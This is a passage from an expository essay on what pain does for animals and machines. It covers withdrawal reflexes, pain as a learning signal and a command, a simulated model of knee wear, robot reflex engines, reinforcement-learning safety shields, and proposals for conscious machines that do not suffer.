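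A reflex gives little advance protection, because it starts only when the stimulus has reached the skin. It does gain a little time, because nociceptors respond before damage begins. *Facets and mechanisms of adaptive pain behavior* (Morrison, Perini and Dunham, 2013) gives the threshold of heat nociceptors as about 38 to 42°C, whereas proteins in the tissue start to break down at about 45°C. This margin helps a person whose hand is already on the stove, but it does not keep them from touching a stove that is glowing red.

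Reflexes that run through the brainstem are slightly more anticipatory than spinal reflexes. A shock to the nerve at the wrist makes people blink. The blink is strongest when the hand is close to the face, and expectation also affects it. In monkeys, some cells in the parietal cortex respond both to painful heat on a patch of the face and to the sight of a threat approaching that patch. Anticipation therefore comes in degrees, and the spinal reflex involves very little.

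A reflex also stops soon after contact ends, so it cannot rest a sprained ankle, and it misses damage that builds up below its threshold. Morrison and colleagues give the example of someone who moves a cold drink to the other hand before the first hand gets cold enough to excite its nociceptors. They suspect that the nervous system predicts numbness from past experience, but nobody has tested this.

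Finally, a reflex cannot weigh harm against gain. Someone carrying a pan of boiling soup past a child should put up with a burned hand until the pan is on the table. The brain can hold the reflex back, but only if it represents how bad the burn is and compares that with how bad dropping the pan would be.

### Pain as a teaching signal

In *Pain* (2019), the neuroscientist Ben Seymour argues that pain evolved mainly for learning. When a child touches a hot stove, the reflex limits the burn, but most of the benefit comes later, each time the child avoids the stove.

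This kind of learning is hard when the harm comes at the end of a long chain of events. If five actions lead to a burn, the child has to work out which of them was the mistake, which engineers call the credit assignment problem. Seymour thinks the brain solves it much as reinforcement learning does, a family of methods by which a program learns from trial and error. The learner stores a prediction of harm for each action and corrects it after every step:

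new prediction = old prediction + learning rate × (harm just received + prediction for the next step − old prediction)

Suppose the burn counts as 1, every prediction starts at 0 and the learning rate is one half. After the first burn, only the fifth action has a warning, of 0.5. On the second run, the fourth action gains half of that, 0.25, before the burn happens. By the fifth run, the first action has a warning of about 0.03. An action that the child also takes on days without a burn loses its warning, so over time the warnings end up on the actions that reliably lead to harm.

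The part in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the learner expected and what happened. The learner therefore learns little from an expected pain and a lot from an unexpected one, a pattern that *Pain, decisions, and actions* (2013) reports in studies of fear conditioning. The learner also learns when an expected pain doesn't come. *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain* (2022) describes a patient who finds, some weeks after knee surgery, that bending the knee no longer hurts, and so learns that the movement is safe again.

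Seymour distinguishes nociception, which detects the heat, from the teaching signal, which sets how much the heat counts in learning. That amount can vary with the situation. He also asks whether the teaching signal is consciously felt pain or a separate, subconscious quantity. The rule above works the same way in either case, since it needs a number for harm and somewhere to store the predictions.

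### Pain as a command

The philosopher Colin Klein argues in *What the body commands* (2015) that pains are commands. In *Imperativism* (2015), a summary for a philosophy blog, he gives every pain the same form: "Keep B from E (with priority P)!" B is a body part, E is a kind of action, and P is a rank that accounts for the pain's intensity. On this theory, an ache in the ankle is a command to keep the ankle from bearing weight, and the pain of a burned arm is a command to keep a patch of skin from contact.

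On this view a pain is a command and carries no information about what is wrong. It does not need to, since someone who obeys it will usually give the body time to heal. A command cannot be true or false, only obeyed or disobeyed. Klein uses this to explain pain in a missing limb, which is misleading in the same way as "Close the door!" in a room without a door.

The priority P provides one thing that reflexes lack, a way to compare pain with other reasons for acting. If every pain has a rank, an agent holding a hot bowl of soup can carry it to the table before letting go.

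Klein's account separates pain from suffering more sharply than most. In *Pain vs Suffering*, he argues that pain can motivate without feeling bad, just as mild hunger gets people to eat without being unpleasant. Someone who feels a slight pain from sitting too long shifts in the chair and does nothing more about it. Suffering, on his view, is a further state directed at the pain itself. Ankle pain motivates a person to rest the ankle, while suffering motivates them to get rid of the pain, perhaps by taking morphine so they can keep exercising, which makes the injury worse.

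Seamus Barker replied in a comment on the post that a sensation too mild to bother anyone is not yet a pain, and that pain motivates only once it becomes suffering. If Barker is right, the person in the chair moved for some other reason. Klein and Barker disagree partly about the word "pain", but their disagreement matters here because Klein's mild pains are among the few everyday examples of a felt signal that protects without being unpleasant. Under the IASP's definition, they would not be pains.

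Other philosophers object that pain must be more than a command. *The Imperative View of Pain* (2011) argues this from cases in which some components of pain occur without others. Asymbolia is a difficult case for Klein because the command does not move the patients. Headaches and cancer pain pose a different problem, because protecting the head or the tumour does no good. Klein answers in another of the *Imperativism* posts that a headache is still a command to protect the head, even if obeying it is useless.

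None of this explains why the order has to be felt. Klein offers his theory as an account of conscious sensations, but a spinal circuit that keeps a paw away from a pin also fits his formula, which specifies a body part, an action and a strength. The formula describes what pain makes an animal do, and an unfelt state could fit that description.

### Pain as a reason to rest

Patrick Wall, who helped to describe Miss C., noticed that people often feel nothing when they are seriously injured and hurt badly later. Pain that comes late cannot warn of the injury, so he linked it to recovery. In a line from 1999 that Morrison and colleagues quote, he asked whether pain marks a stimulus or "a stage reached in a series of possible actions." Edgar Walters and Amanda Williams, who have written together on how pain evolved, propose that pain promotes vigilance as well as rest. An injured animal is slower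 and easier to catch, so it has reason to react to smaller threats than a healthy animal would.

*Homeostasis after injury* (Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour, 2026) presents a small mathematical model of pain as a guide to recovery. The agent is either injured or healthy but cannot tell which, so it holds a belief b, the probability that it is injured. It can rest, return to demanding activity, or probe the injury, for example by putting a little weight on the leg.

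| Action | Value if injured | Value if healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding activity | −400 | +100 |
| Rest | +100 | −100 |
| Probe the injury | −4 | 0 |

If the agent had to choose at once between activity and rest, activity would be worth 100 − 500b and rest 200b − 100, where b is the chance it assigns to being injured. It should then rest when b is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Because it can also probe, it does better to put up with several small pains first and choose once it is surer. This would explain why people press on a bruise or keep testing a sore back.

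Mahajan and colleagues identify the belief b with the lasting ache that follows an injury. On this view, the ache is an estimate of the body's state and can be wrong. They simulated an agent whose injury had already healed and raised the penalty for probing from 4 to 16. The agent stopped probing and did nothing instead, which carried almost no penalty but gave it little information. Its belief that it was injured lasted longer, and it more often ended up resting when it should have been active. They suggest this is one route to chronic pain, in which avoiding pain removes the evidence that it is safe to move.

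The model explains well why protection after an injury must outlast the stimulus. It does not show whether the ache must be felt, because it equates pain with belief "as a substantial simplification" and represents that belief as a number between 0 and 1.

### A signal that lasts and a signal that is felt

In all these accounts, an animal needs a record of harm that lasts after contact ends and affects its later behavior. The teaching signal leaves stored predictions, and Mahajan and colleagues' agent carries its belief from one moment to the next. Without such a record, a burn today could not stop a child from touching the stove tomorrow. One would expect both Miss C.'s ruined joints and the decerebrate rats' neglect of their wounds if this record were missing.

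Evidence that a lasting record of harm protects an animal does not show that the animal must feel the record as unpleasant for it to work. People often infer the second claim from the first because, in humans, a lasting record of harm usually comes with a feeling.

The idea that protection from injury requires felt pain is an old one. In *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's play about artificial workers, the robots damage themselves because they feel almost no bodily pain, and a scientist named Gall sets out to give them some. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes for a Skin-Covered Robot* (2026) retells the story but concludes that a robot needs artificial nociception, not subjective pain.

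Brand's experience with the gloves, whose warnings patients ignored or switched off, is the best practical argument on Gall's side. Roughly, the argument is that an agent that can treat a warning as mere information will ignore it whenever the immediate benefit is large enough, but cannot so easily ignore a state it already wants to escape. So a signal that protects reliably has to be unpleasant and impossible for the agent to turn off.

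Klein's distinction weakens the middle step. If unpleasantness motivates people to end the signal, it protects them only when the easiest way to do that is to stop the damaging action, and Brand's patients had an easier way. Much of the protection would then come from the signal being hard to escape and weighing heavily in decisions, and an unfelt signal could have both properties.

An unfelt signal could also be too strong. An animal with an injured leg may still have to run from a predator, so a signal it could never override would sometimes be fatal. Protection needs a signal that is hard to ignore but that a greater need can override. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) attributes this role to feeling. In its account, fixed routines regulate most bodily needs without feeling. The organism feels a need only when that need takes priority and the organism is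 uncertain how to meet it, so it must act voluntarily. Breathing is the standard example, since people hardly notice it until something obstructs it.

The breathing example is persuasive about when feelings occur, and it fits withdrawal reflexes well, since they are fixed routines that run without feeling. It is less persuasive about what feeling contributes. In the paper's most deflationary sense of the terms, a feeling is just a subjective state with a positive or negative quality that takes priority over unfelt states. If feeling is only a matter of prioritising needs in the right way, an agent that does so feels by definition. If feeling is something more, the example shows only that it accompanies the prioritising.

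The philosopher David Pearce argues that protection does not require suffering. He proposes using biotechnology to abolish suffering while keeping the signalling, either by having artificial devices take over nociception or by replacing pain with dips in a permanently high level of well-being. Under the second option, a person who burned a hand would feel less good than usual but never bad.

Part of this argument is mathematically sound. A learner of the kind Seymour describes chooses by comparing predictions. If touching the stove is worth −10 and leaving it alone is worth 0, adding 100 to both gives 90 and 100, and the learner still leaves the stove alone. In a task of fixed length, adding the same amount to every step never changes which choice is best. When an action ends the task, the addition can change the best choice, because each further step is worth 100 more. This gives the learner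 a new reason to keep going, which is hardly a drawback for an agent that should stay alive.

The biological evidence is less favourable to Pearce's proposal for a protective signal that is pleasant at every level. Seymour cites evidence that the brain learns about pain and relief in parallel, as two sets of values, one approximating the worst that could follow from an action and the other the best. He argues that keeping them apart allows safer behaviour. Putting everything on one scale of well-being might lose that advantage. Jo Cameron's case is also discouraging, since she lived with almost no pain and kept burning herself. However, her signal was mostly missing, whereas Pearce's would be present. Nobody has tested a person or animal with such a signal.

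Spinal rats give Pearce's side limited support. If a spinal cord cut off from the brain feels nothing, these rats learned from an unfelt signal, but they learned only to adjust a reflex. Ordinary computer programs learn arbitrary new actions from penalties, so if they feel nothing, broad avoidance learning does not always require feeling. It may still require feeling in mammals, whose brains may have no other way to do it.

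Philosophers disagree about what pain is, and what a felt signal could add depends on the answer. *The Pain Axis* (2026) lists the main candidates: an experience with a certain felt quality, a perception of a disturbance in the body, an evaluation of that disturbance as bad, or a command to protect. If pain is only an evaluation or a command, a machine with the right kind of retained penalty signal might already have it, and there would be no unfelt version to compare it with. If pain is a further felt quality, the same behaviour could in principle occur without it, and it becomes hard to say what the feeling does. One possibility is that it does nothing, as in Huxley's comparison of consciousness to a steam whistle that has no effect on the locomotive's machinery.

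### A simulated knee that wears out

A computer model can test whether a retained signal protects a body without any programmed feeling, though it cannot settle what feeling is. Maass (2026) runs this test in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, a September 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Maass simulates 2,000 floor layers, whose knees wear out because they spend much of the day kneeling. Each starts work at 16 and can work until 65.

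The wear equation is simple. If M is the integrity of the joint, d the wear caused by the year's work and κ (kappa) the body's resistance to wear, then

M next year = M this year − d ÷ κ

Each body has its own resistance to wear, κ, which the simulated worker never sees. The values vary enough that a body one standard deviation below the typical one wears about 1.5 times as fast under the same work. Two bodies with different resistance diverge only in proportion to the wear they have already suffered, so the worker can learn how tough its knee is only by damaging it.

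The worker does receive a noisy signal that rises with the load on the joint and with the damage already there. Once a year it chooses a mix of eight kinds of work. It picks the mix with the highest estimated output, as long as the total cost stays under a ceiling:

sum over all jobs of (share of time × remembered cost) ≤ 0.38

Maass calls these "felt" costs, but they are stored numbers. The worker learns a job's cost only by doing the job, and it assigns a cost of zero to any job whose cost it has not recorded.

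That last assumption explains why forgetting undoes the protection. Laying floors has the highest output, 100, and a knee load of 90. Laying carpet has an output of 90 and a load of 75, and work on screed, the layer under the floor, has 75 and 55. Simplified to one job at a time, the process runs like this:

1. The worker lays floors, and the signal pushes the remembered cost above the ceiling.
2. It switches to the best-paid job with no recorded cost, which is carpet. The load falls only from 90 to 75, because the worker is looking for the highest output and not the gentlest job.
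3. A worker that remembers only the latest year's work now has a cost for carpet and none for floors. Floors look free again, so it goes back to them.
4. A worker that retains everything has costs for both, and moves on to gentler work.

A "day" in the paper is one yearly decision, so forgetting overnight means forgetting between one year's choice and the next. The forgetful workers returned to the heavy work an average of 6.6 times in a career, while those that remembered never did. Workers that kept no record, not even of the year just ended, gained nothing from the signal.

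| Simulated worker | Works until age | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Signal, but forgets jobs it did not do last year | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Signal, with full retention | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| No signal, spares the knee from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |

Retention accounts for most of the 4.4 extra years. No worker lost any years by having the signal and the memory, though 23 per cent lost some output.

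The worker that spared its knee from the start lasted longest but produced less than the worker with full retention, about 9 per cent less per year worked. It gave up the best-paid work even while its knee could still handle it. Maass does not count this worker as a fair comparison because it starts with information about which jobs are gentle, which a newcomer to the trade would not have.

That is a reasonable way to ask how much the signal helps an ignorant individual, but real agents are rarely so ignorant. Animals inherit reflexes, and apprentices can learn from older colleagues. Maass tuned fixed schedules, which used no signal, on other simulated bodies. One kept workers going until 61.6, and another gave an output of 37.0 at the same career length as full retention. A rule that capped kneeling for everybody reversed the main result. The signal and memory then shortened careers by an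 average of one year, and 44 per cent of workers lost time. A retained signal is therefore most useful where nobody has worked out a good rule in advance.

### When remembering costs more than it saves

In a second simulated world, a care robot lifts patients until it loses its certification. The robot lasted 51.5 months without a signal and 323 months with a signal but no memory. Adding memory to the signal reduced this to 289 months, and the robot also did less work.

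The robot does not need memory to find the gentlest activity, because it can calculate how gentle each activity is, including those it has never tried, from its motor signals and a known table of loads. Memory only made it more cautious, raising the share of time it spent on the gentlest activity from 24 to 44 per cent, which Maass describes as over-protection. In Mahajan and colleagues' model, a record of harm similarly keeps the agent from useful activity, although that record is wrong, while the robot's is only redundant.

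A third world gives the opposite result. Each machine in a fleet has one hidden type of work that it cannot tolerate, and the third incident destroys the machine. Policies trained with the signal and the memory lost 15 per cent of machines, compared with 55 per cent without the signal and 53 per cent without the memory. But when Maass trained the policies by a different method, machines without the memory survived just as well. They had access to their previous action and seem to have used it as a reminder. A record of harm therefore has to persist, but it does not have to be kept in a dedicated memory.

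Maass states that "nothing affective is implemented". The floor layers do not try to reduce the signal, which has zero weight in what they maximise and only limits their choices. If these programs feel nothing, the simulation is an example of a retained signal that protects without anyone minding it. It cannot show that feeling is useless to an animal, because it has no version with feeling for comparison.

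The model's support for memory comes partly from its assumptions. It treats untried jobs as having no cost, so a worker who can't remember a job is bound to be drawn back to it. When Maass instead gave the workers a rough idea of each job's usual cost, those without memory did markedly better. In policies trained over many simulated careers, removing the knee worker's memory made no reliable difference, and a cleaner version of that test went against the theory. Maass blames a flaw in the test, which is possible, but the flaw came to light only after the result. The paper reports these failures openly, and also reports that every error corrected made the main effect larger. Independent researchers would need to rebuild the model before anyone relied on its numbers.

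The comparison closest to asymbolia is also the least clear. Maass trained some floor layers to receive the signal but give it no weight. In one table, 9.7 per cent of them lost their trade early, compared with 1.8 per cent of those that gave it weight, but elsewhere the paper reports that removing the weight made no difference in this trade.

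## Reflex layers in robots and learning agents

Maass's simulated workers record harm but have no reflex. Most real robots built with withdrawal reflexes pull away from a contact and go back to work without recording it. Shields do a similar job in software that learns by trial and error. Some people may hope that fixed layers like these could keep a machine safe without giving it anything like pain.

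### Reflexes that override the motion planner

In 2017 the roboticists Kuehn and Haddadin introduced an "artificial robot nervous system". According to *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann, 2026), artificial neurons in a model of skin encoded each collision in the frequency of their pulses, and the robot reacted with one of several preset reflexes, depending on the severity. By the IASP's definitions, what the system does is closer to nociception than to pain, although the title of Kuehn and Haddadin's paper refers to teaching robots "how to feel pain".

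Haddadin, Vorndamme and others later built a reflex engine, a program that overrides the robot's normal motion planner during a collision. They classify reflexes by how much they disrupt the task. A task-preserving reflex keeps the arm on its path and changes only the timing. A task-relaxing reflex lets the arm leave the path briefly, and a task-abandoning reflex suspends the task.

*Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Škerlj and Haddadin, 2026) describes a newer reflex engine for a robot arm. It checks the position, speed and torque of every joint, and the force on the hand, against preset limits a thousand times a second. If any value passes its limit, a reflex takes over from the running controller in less than 0.1 ms. Standard open-source software took about 210 ms to make the same switch, longer than an entire human withdrawal reflex.

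In 30 trials, the arm drove its hand into a rigid surface at up to 26 centimetres per second, with the force limit set at 15 newtons. The reflex made the arm go limp, with its motors holding up only its own weight. This relieved the force in 0.12 seconds on average, but the first peak was still well above 15 newtons. Škerlj and Haddadin explain that no reflex can lower that peak, because the first 10 to 20 milliseconds of a collision depend on the arm's inertia. A reflex can, however, prevent the crushing that follows. The manufacturer's emergency stop locks the brakes, which can leave a person clamped between the arm and a table.

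After this reflex, the arm resumes its work only when someone pushes it with a force of more than 10 newtons, so a person decides when the danger is over. Škerlj and Haddadin also had to choose the limits and the reaction for each test in advance, and they note that the right choice depends on the application.

### Three ways for an arm to withdraw

Babayeva and colleagues, at the Czech Technical University in Prague, compared several ways for a robot arm to withdraw when a person touches it. They covered a six-jointed industrial arm with ten pressure pads. Each pad reports a single pressure about 25 times a second, so the controller can identify which pad was touched but not where on the pad. In factories, the same pads simply stop the robot when anything touches it.

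The controller converts the rise in pressure into a gain, G, between 0 (no withdrawal) and 1 (full withdrawal). Babayeva and colleagues took the scale from an experiment in which Serrao and colleagues gave people shocks at one to four times their pain threshold. The arm did not move at one or two times the threshold, but the elbow bent by about 2.3° at three times and 6.5° at four times. The ratio of these angles is about 0.35, so the gain reaches 0.35 at the top of the moderate pressure range and 1 at the top of the strong range.

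For a moderate rise in pressure p, between 6 and 12 hectopascals (hPa), the formula is

G = 0.35 × S((p − 6) ÷ 6)

S is a gentle S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

S(x) = (σ(x) − σ(0)) ÷ (σ(1) − σ(0)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−3(x − 0.5)))

A similar curve takes G from 0.35 to 1 between 12 and 20 hPa. Below 6 hPa, the arm does not withdraw.

If someone presses the forearm hard enough to raise the pressure by 9 hPa, x = (9 − 6) ÷ 6 = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.5, σ(0) is about 0.18 and σ(1) is about 0.82, S is 0.32 ÷ 0.64 = 0.5, and G is 0.175. In the reflex modelled on the human arm, each joint turns by the product of G, a weight for the touched region and the joint's full range. The elbow therefore turns by 0.175 × 0.8 × 146°, or about 20°, the shoulder by about 7° and the wrist by about 3°.

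The researchers compared this reflex with two simpler ones. Fifteen people spent about five minutes with each, pressing whichever pad turned from blue to red while the arm traced a figure of eight.

| Reflex | What the arm does | Participants' votes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Turns four joints by 20°, 35°, 73° and 36.5°, wherever the touch and however hard | Safest (by 7 votes), most natural (by 2), most human-like (by 1) |
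| Location-dependent | Turns the joints that a human arm would use for a touch in that place, further for harder presses | First on no question |
| Cartesian | Moves the touched pad straight away from the contact for half a second, faster for harder presses | Most appropriate reaction to touch (by 1) |

Participants preferred the uniform reflex to the biologically modelled one and, on a separate scale, rated it significantly more natural. With only 15 people, the narrow margins mean little. Even the lead on safety is less clear than it looks, because scores on a standard questionnaire on perceived safety were almost the same for all three.

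Babayeva and colleagues attribute the preference for the uniform reflex to its predictability, and participants did say that it was easy to learn and that this made it feel safer. But the reflexes also differed in size. A press of 9 hPa on the forearm turned the elbow by 73° in the uniform reflex and by only 20° in the location-dependent one. Some participants may have liked an arm that moved clearly out of the way.

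The location-dependent reflex copied the joints that a human arm bends, but a robot's joints are arranged differently. In some postures, part of the arm moved towards the participant while another part withdrew. The rat reflexes studied by Schouenborg's group suggest that the important thing to copy may be where the skin goes. The Cartesian reflex calculates this and always moves the touched surface away. The uniform reflex does not, although participants felt safest with it. The study measured people's impressions of the reflexes, and a harmless finger press could not show how well any of them would protect the arm.

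After each withdrawal, the arm returns to the exact pose it had when someone touched it and continues its task, much as Woolf's decerebrate rats went back to grooming. It doesn't check whether the contact has ended, so an arm that had touched a hot pipe would return to the pipe. Other researchers have tried to give robots a longer memory of harm. According to Babayeva and colleagues, Feng and Zeng built a network of artificial neurons in 2022 that models actual and anticipated injury, and tested it on real robots in two tasks.

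### A reflex and a learned controller in the same body

A reflex can briefly take complete control of an arm bolted to a table. A walking robot has to keep its balance while it withdraws, so its ordinary controller must keep working during the reflex. In *ReflexArc*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in a humanoid robot controlled by a policy, a trained neural network that sets the position of every joint 50 times a second. A signal passing through the policy may be delayed by up to 20 ms until the next update.

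The researchers put patches of pressure-sensitive fabric on the robot's wrists, elbows, knees, chest, back and feet. When something hits a patch, a separate program calculates a withdrawal pose for the whole body and sends it to the motors within 10 ms, bypassing the policy. The policy receives the contact information later, much as a signal from a person's foot reaches the cortex after it reaches the motor neurons. The calculation keeps the supporting feet in place and limits how far the centre of mass can shift sideways. Blivis and colleagues' rats also had to keep their balance when rearing, and they did so by withdrawing later or not at all.

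To test whether speed mattered, Wang and colleagues had the robot swing an arm down onto a box, with the same reflex either immediate or delayed by 20 ms. The immediate reflex lowered the first peak of force from 21.6 to 14.3 newtons and more than halved the impulse, the force added up over the time of contact. This seems to contradict Škerlj and Haddadin's claim that no reflex can lower the first peak. The soft material probably explains the difference. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a compliant layer delayed the peak by a few tens of milliseconds, giving a reflex time to act, whereas Škerlj and Haddadin's arm hit a rigid surface.

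The policy then partly undid the withdrawal, because engineers train such policies to correct any deviation from the planned movement. To counter this, Wang and colleagues subtracted the reflex movement from the joint positions that the policy receives and added it back to the policy's commands. In training, they also penalised the policy for acting differently from how it would have acted without a reflex. With these measures, the robot held the struck part 11.1 centimetres away from the obstacle over the next second, compared with 6.7 centimetres without them.

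The robot often hit the same obstacle again after a successful withdrawal. This happened in 88 per cent of trials when the researchers left out the training that makes the robot walk away afterwards, and in 59 per cent when they included it. A leg can similarly fall back against a heater after a spinal cord injury. The robot is also protected only where fabric patches cover it, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

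*BARE* (2026) describes another humanoid design, which estimates the risk of a collision for each part of the body from the motion of nearby obstacles. When the risk passes a threshold, the system chooses an evasive movement from a library recovered from videos of people. Its makers call this reflexive evasion. It resembles the brainstem blink more than the spinal reflex because it responds to objects that have not yet touched the body.

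### How a shield works

In reinforcement learning, an agent may have to take a dangerous action before it can learn to avoid it. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, proposed a shield that rules out such actions from the first moment of training. They construct it in four steps:

1. They write the safety rule in a formal language, in which a computer can check every sequence of events.
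2. They write a simplified model of how the agent's surroundings can behave. It doesn't have to be precise, but it must include everything that could really happen.
3. A program treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings always make the worst possible move for the agent. It finds every state from which the agent can keep the rule for ever, whatever happens.
4. While the agent is running, the shield allows an action only if every possible result is one of those states.

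Their example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre flows out whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

Because of the three-second rule, the agent has to stop filling the tank well before it is full. If it opens the valve at 93 litres, the level can reach 99 after three seconds, with 2 litres a second coming in and nothing going out. At 94 litres, the level could reach 100, which is not allowed, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93. The tank can also lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again. Closing the valve at 4 litres leaves at least 1, while closing it at 3 could leave none, so the shield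 keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. Between these limits, the agent can choose either action.

Heat nociceptors have a fixed safety margin, while the program computes the shield's margin from how far things could go wrong before the agent can act again. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. The designer of a post-posed shield also has to decide what the agent should learn when the shield replaces an action. One option is to punish the agent for the unsafe choice, even though it never took effect. The other is to give the unsafe choice the safe replacement's reward, but then the agent may keep proposing dangerous actions indefinitely,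 because the shield always replaces them with safe ones.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in several simulations. A simulated car with a shield never hit a wall, while one without a shield was still crashing at the end of training. In one grid world, a robot had to visit two regions without hitting a moving opponent. The only version that found the best route had a shield that did not punish unsafe choices and let the agent submit a ranked list of three actions instead of one. Versions with punishment settled for a worse route, so punishing the agent for actions that had done no harm seems to have hindered its learning.

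### What newer shields can guarantee

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a shield that replaces an agent's actions can force it into safe choices that are worse for its task. But *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can avoid this loss if it trains with a shield that prevents every violation and blocks nothing else. Such an agent eventually does as well as any safe agent could. The two claims are compatible, because an agent that trained without a shield has never had to find a good safe alternative. A shield that meets the proof's conditions is difficult to build outside a simulation.

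An agent can also do its task well without being safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents that must cross a simulated area without slipping into lava. Agents with a shield learned quickly and rarely slipped. The agent without one eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping throughout training. In another test, the agent without a shield never learned to escape an adversary that chased it.

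The hardest part of the original method is modeling the danger, which Alshiekh and colleagues call the main downside of their approach. Researchers now try to learn the model from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a shield designed for the worst case consistent with the data. The shield guarantees safety with high confidence during and after learning, and it restricts the agent less as the model improves. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield continually, but the agent may need to try forbidden actions to collect the data that would show they are safe.

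For complicated robots, engineers often train the filter. In *FAITH* (2026), the part of the agent that performs the task has no safety term in its reward, and safety comes entirely from a learned filter. This filter only approximates the ideal one, so the mathematical guarantee does not cover a deployed robot. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the same filter in training and in use, and the agent learns to choose actions that the filter does not need to override.

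A robot can still act unsafely when its filter has an exact model of what each action will do. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tests a filter that predicts the result of each action with a perfect simulator, on robots whose learned policies work from camera images and instructions. The share of safe runs rose in all eight combinations of policy and test, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. In one combination it rose from 40.4 to just 63.4 per cent, so more than a third of the runs were still unsafe. In each combination, up to seven runs that would have been safe without the filter became unsafe with it.

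### Shield and withdrawal reflex compared

A person has to specify what a shield treats as dangerous. Newer methods can learn how the surroundings behave, but someone still has to write down the rule, such as that a tank must not run dry. In animals, natural selection and early experience determine what counts as dangerous. Robot reflexes are closer to shields in this respect. Babayeva and colleagues found their pressure thresholds by trial and error, and say the values apply only to their robot and its skin.

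A shield can stop an agent before any harm occurs, but only if its model includes the danger. Suppose a cracked pipe drains the water tank at 2 litres a second, twice the maximum in the model. The shield still lets the agent close the valve at 4 litres, and the tank is dry two seconds later, one second before the valve can reopen. Alshiekh and colleagues' method counts any event that the model treats as impossible as a win for the agent, so its guarantee doesn't hold if such an event occurs.

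A withdrawal reflex needs no model of what causes the harm. A nociceptor responds to damaging heat whether it comes from a flame, a laser or an appliance that did not exist when humans evolved. But the reflex cannot prevent a fall from a cliff or harm that builds up slowly. A reflex layer and a layer that relies on a model of harm therefore fail on different dangers, which is a reason to give a robot both.

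An uninjured animal can learn from the signal that triggers a withdrawal reflex, and even an isolated spinal cord learns to some extent. An agent learns from its shield's interventions only if the designer arranges for it. A post-posed shield, which replaces unsafe actions after the agent chooses them, can work with an agent that has finished learning and receives no information about the shield. That agent is much like a person with a complete spinal injury who neither feels nor sees their foot withdraw.

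*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of what happens when a reflex layer is removed. The researchers simulated three robots crossing an area with four obstacles. During training, a filter made the smallest correction needed to prevent each collision. The researchers then switched the filter off. Without it, robots trained with a standard learning method collided in 98.3 per cent of test runs, although they nearly always reached their goals.

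The filter had caused two problems. It had turned many different dangerous proposals into the same safe movement, so the learning method had credited the dangerous proposals with good results. It had also kept the robots away from near-collisions, so the training data contained no examples of how to get out of one. A method that learned only from the movements the robots actually made reduced collisions to 8.0 per cent, but with 16 robots it still led to a collision in every run.

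Gadipudi and colleagues mostly solved the problem by training the robots to copy what the filter would do in a set of generated near-collision states. Without a filter, robots that sensed only their immediate surroundings then had no collisions in 1,800 simulated runs. In 17 of 18 flights with small real drones, every drone reached its goal without touching anything. When the researchers applied the three-robot policy to 16 robots, 7 per cent of runs ended in a collision.

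Animals are less exposed to this problem. Most of the volunteers who lost the reflex under Thorell and colleagues' ankle cuff could still feel pain, which would give them a reason to move the foot and to avoid the source later. A shielded agent may have no other protection. The difference is partly due to timing, since a reflex acts only after the hazard reaches the skin, so the animal can learn from the experience, while a good shield keeps the agent from ever encountering the hazard.

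### Caution without an aversive state

Reflexes and shields suggest a way to protect a machine without risking that it suffers. A protective movement does not require an unpleasant feeling, and a shield can block a dangerous action without signalling to the agent that something bad happened. In Alshiekh and colleagues' version without punishment, an unsafe choice earns the same reward as the safe action that replaces it, so the agent does not learn that the unsafe choice is worse. If suffering requires a state that the agent is driven to escape, this kind of shield does not add one. A designer who is unsure whether a machine can feel would then have a reason to prefer a shield to a penalty that works like pain.

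Agarwal and Edelman (2020), in *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, discuss how to build conscious machines that do not suffer, though they do not consider shields. Following the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, they treat suffering as a negative state that the sufferer cannot wish away. The simplest solution would be to build only machines that are not conscious, which they call zombies, but they doubt that companies would keep to this if consciousness made machines more capable. Metzinger argues that truly intelligent, self-motivated behaviour requires suffering. Some of Edelman's earlier simulations also suggest that positive states alone motivate an agent less well than a mixture of positive and negative ones.

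These doubts concern learning and motivation, which a shield leaves to the rest of the agent. They are a reason to think a shield could replace only part of what pain does, but a weaker reason to think the other part must involve suffering. Maass's programs, for instance, learned to spare their knees without any programmed feeling.

One of Agarwal and Edelman's proposals resembles a reflex layer. The machine would do routine work without a model of itself as a subject, and "sentinel" programs would switch that model on when the machine faced a hard choice, especially one that threatened it. Agarwal and Edelman argue that the machine could not suffer without the model. It would therefore regain the capacity to suffer in an emergency, whereas a reflex would act without that capacity. A builder could use reflexes for anticipated dangers and sentinels for the rest, which would make suffering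 rarer but would not rule it out.

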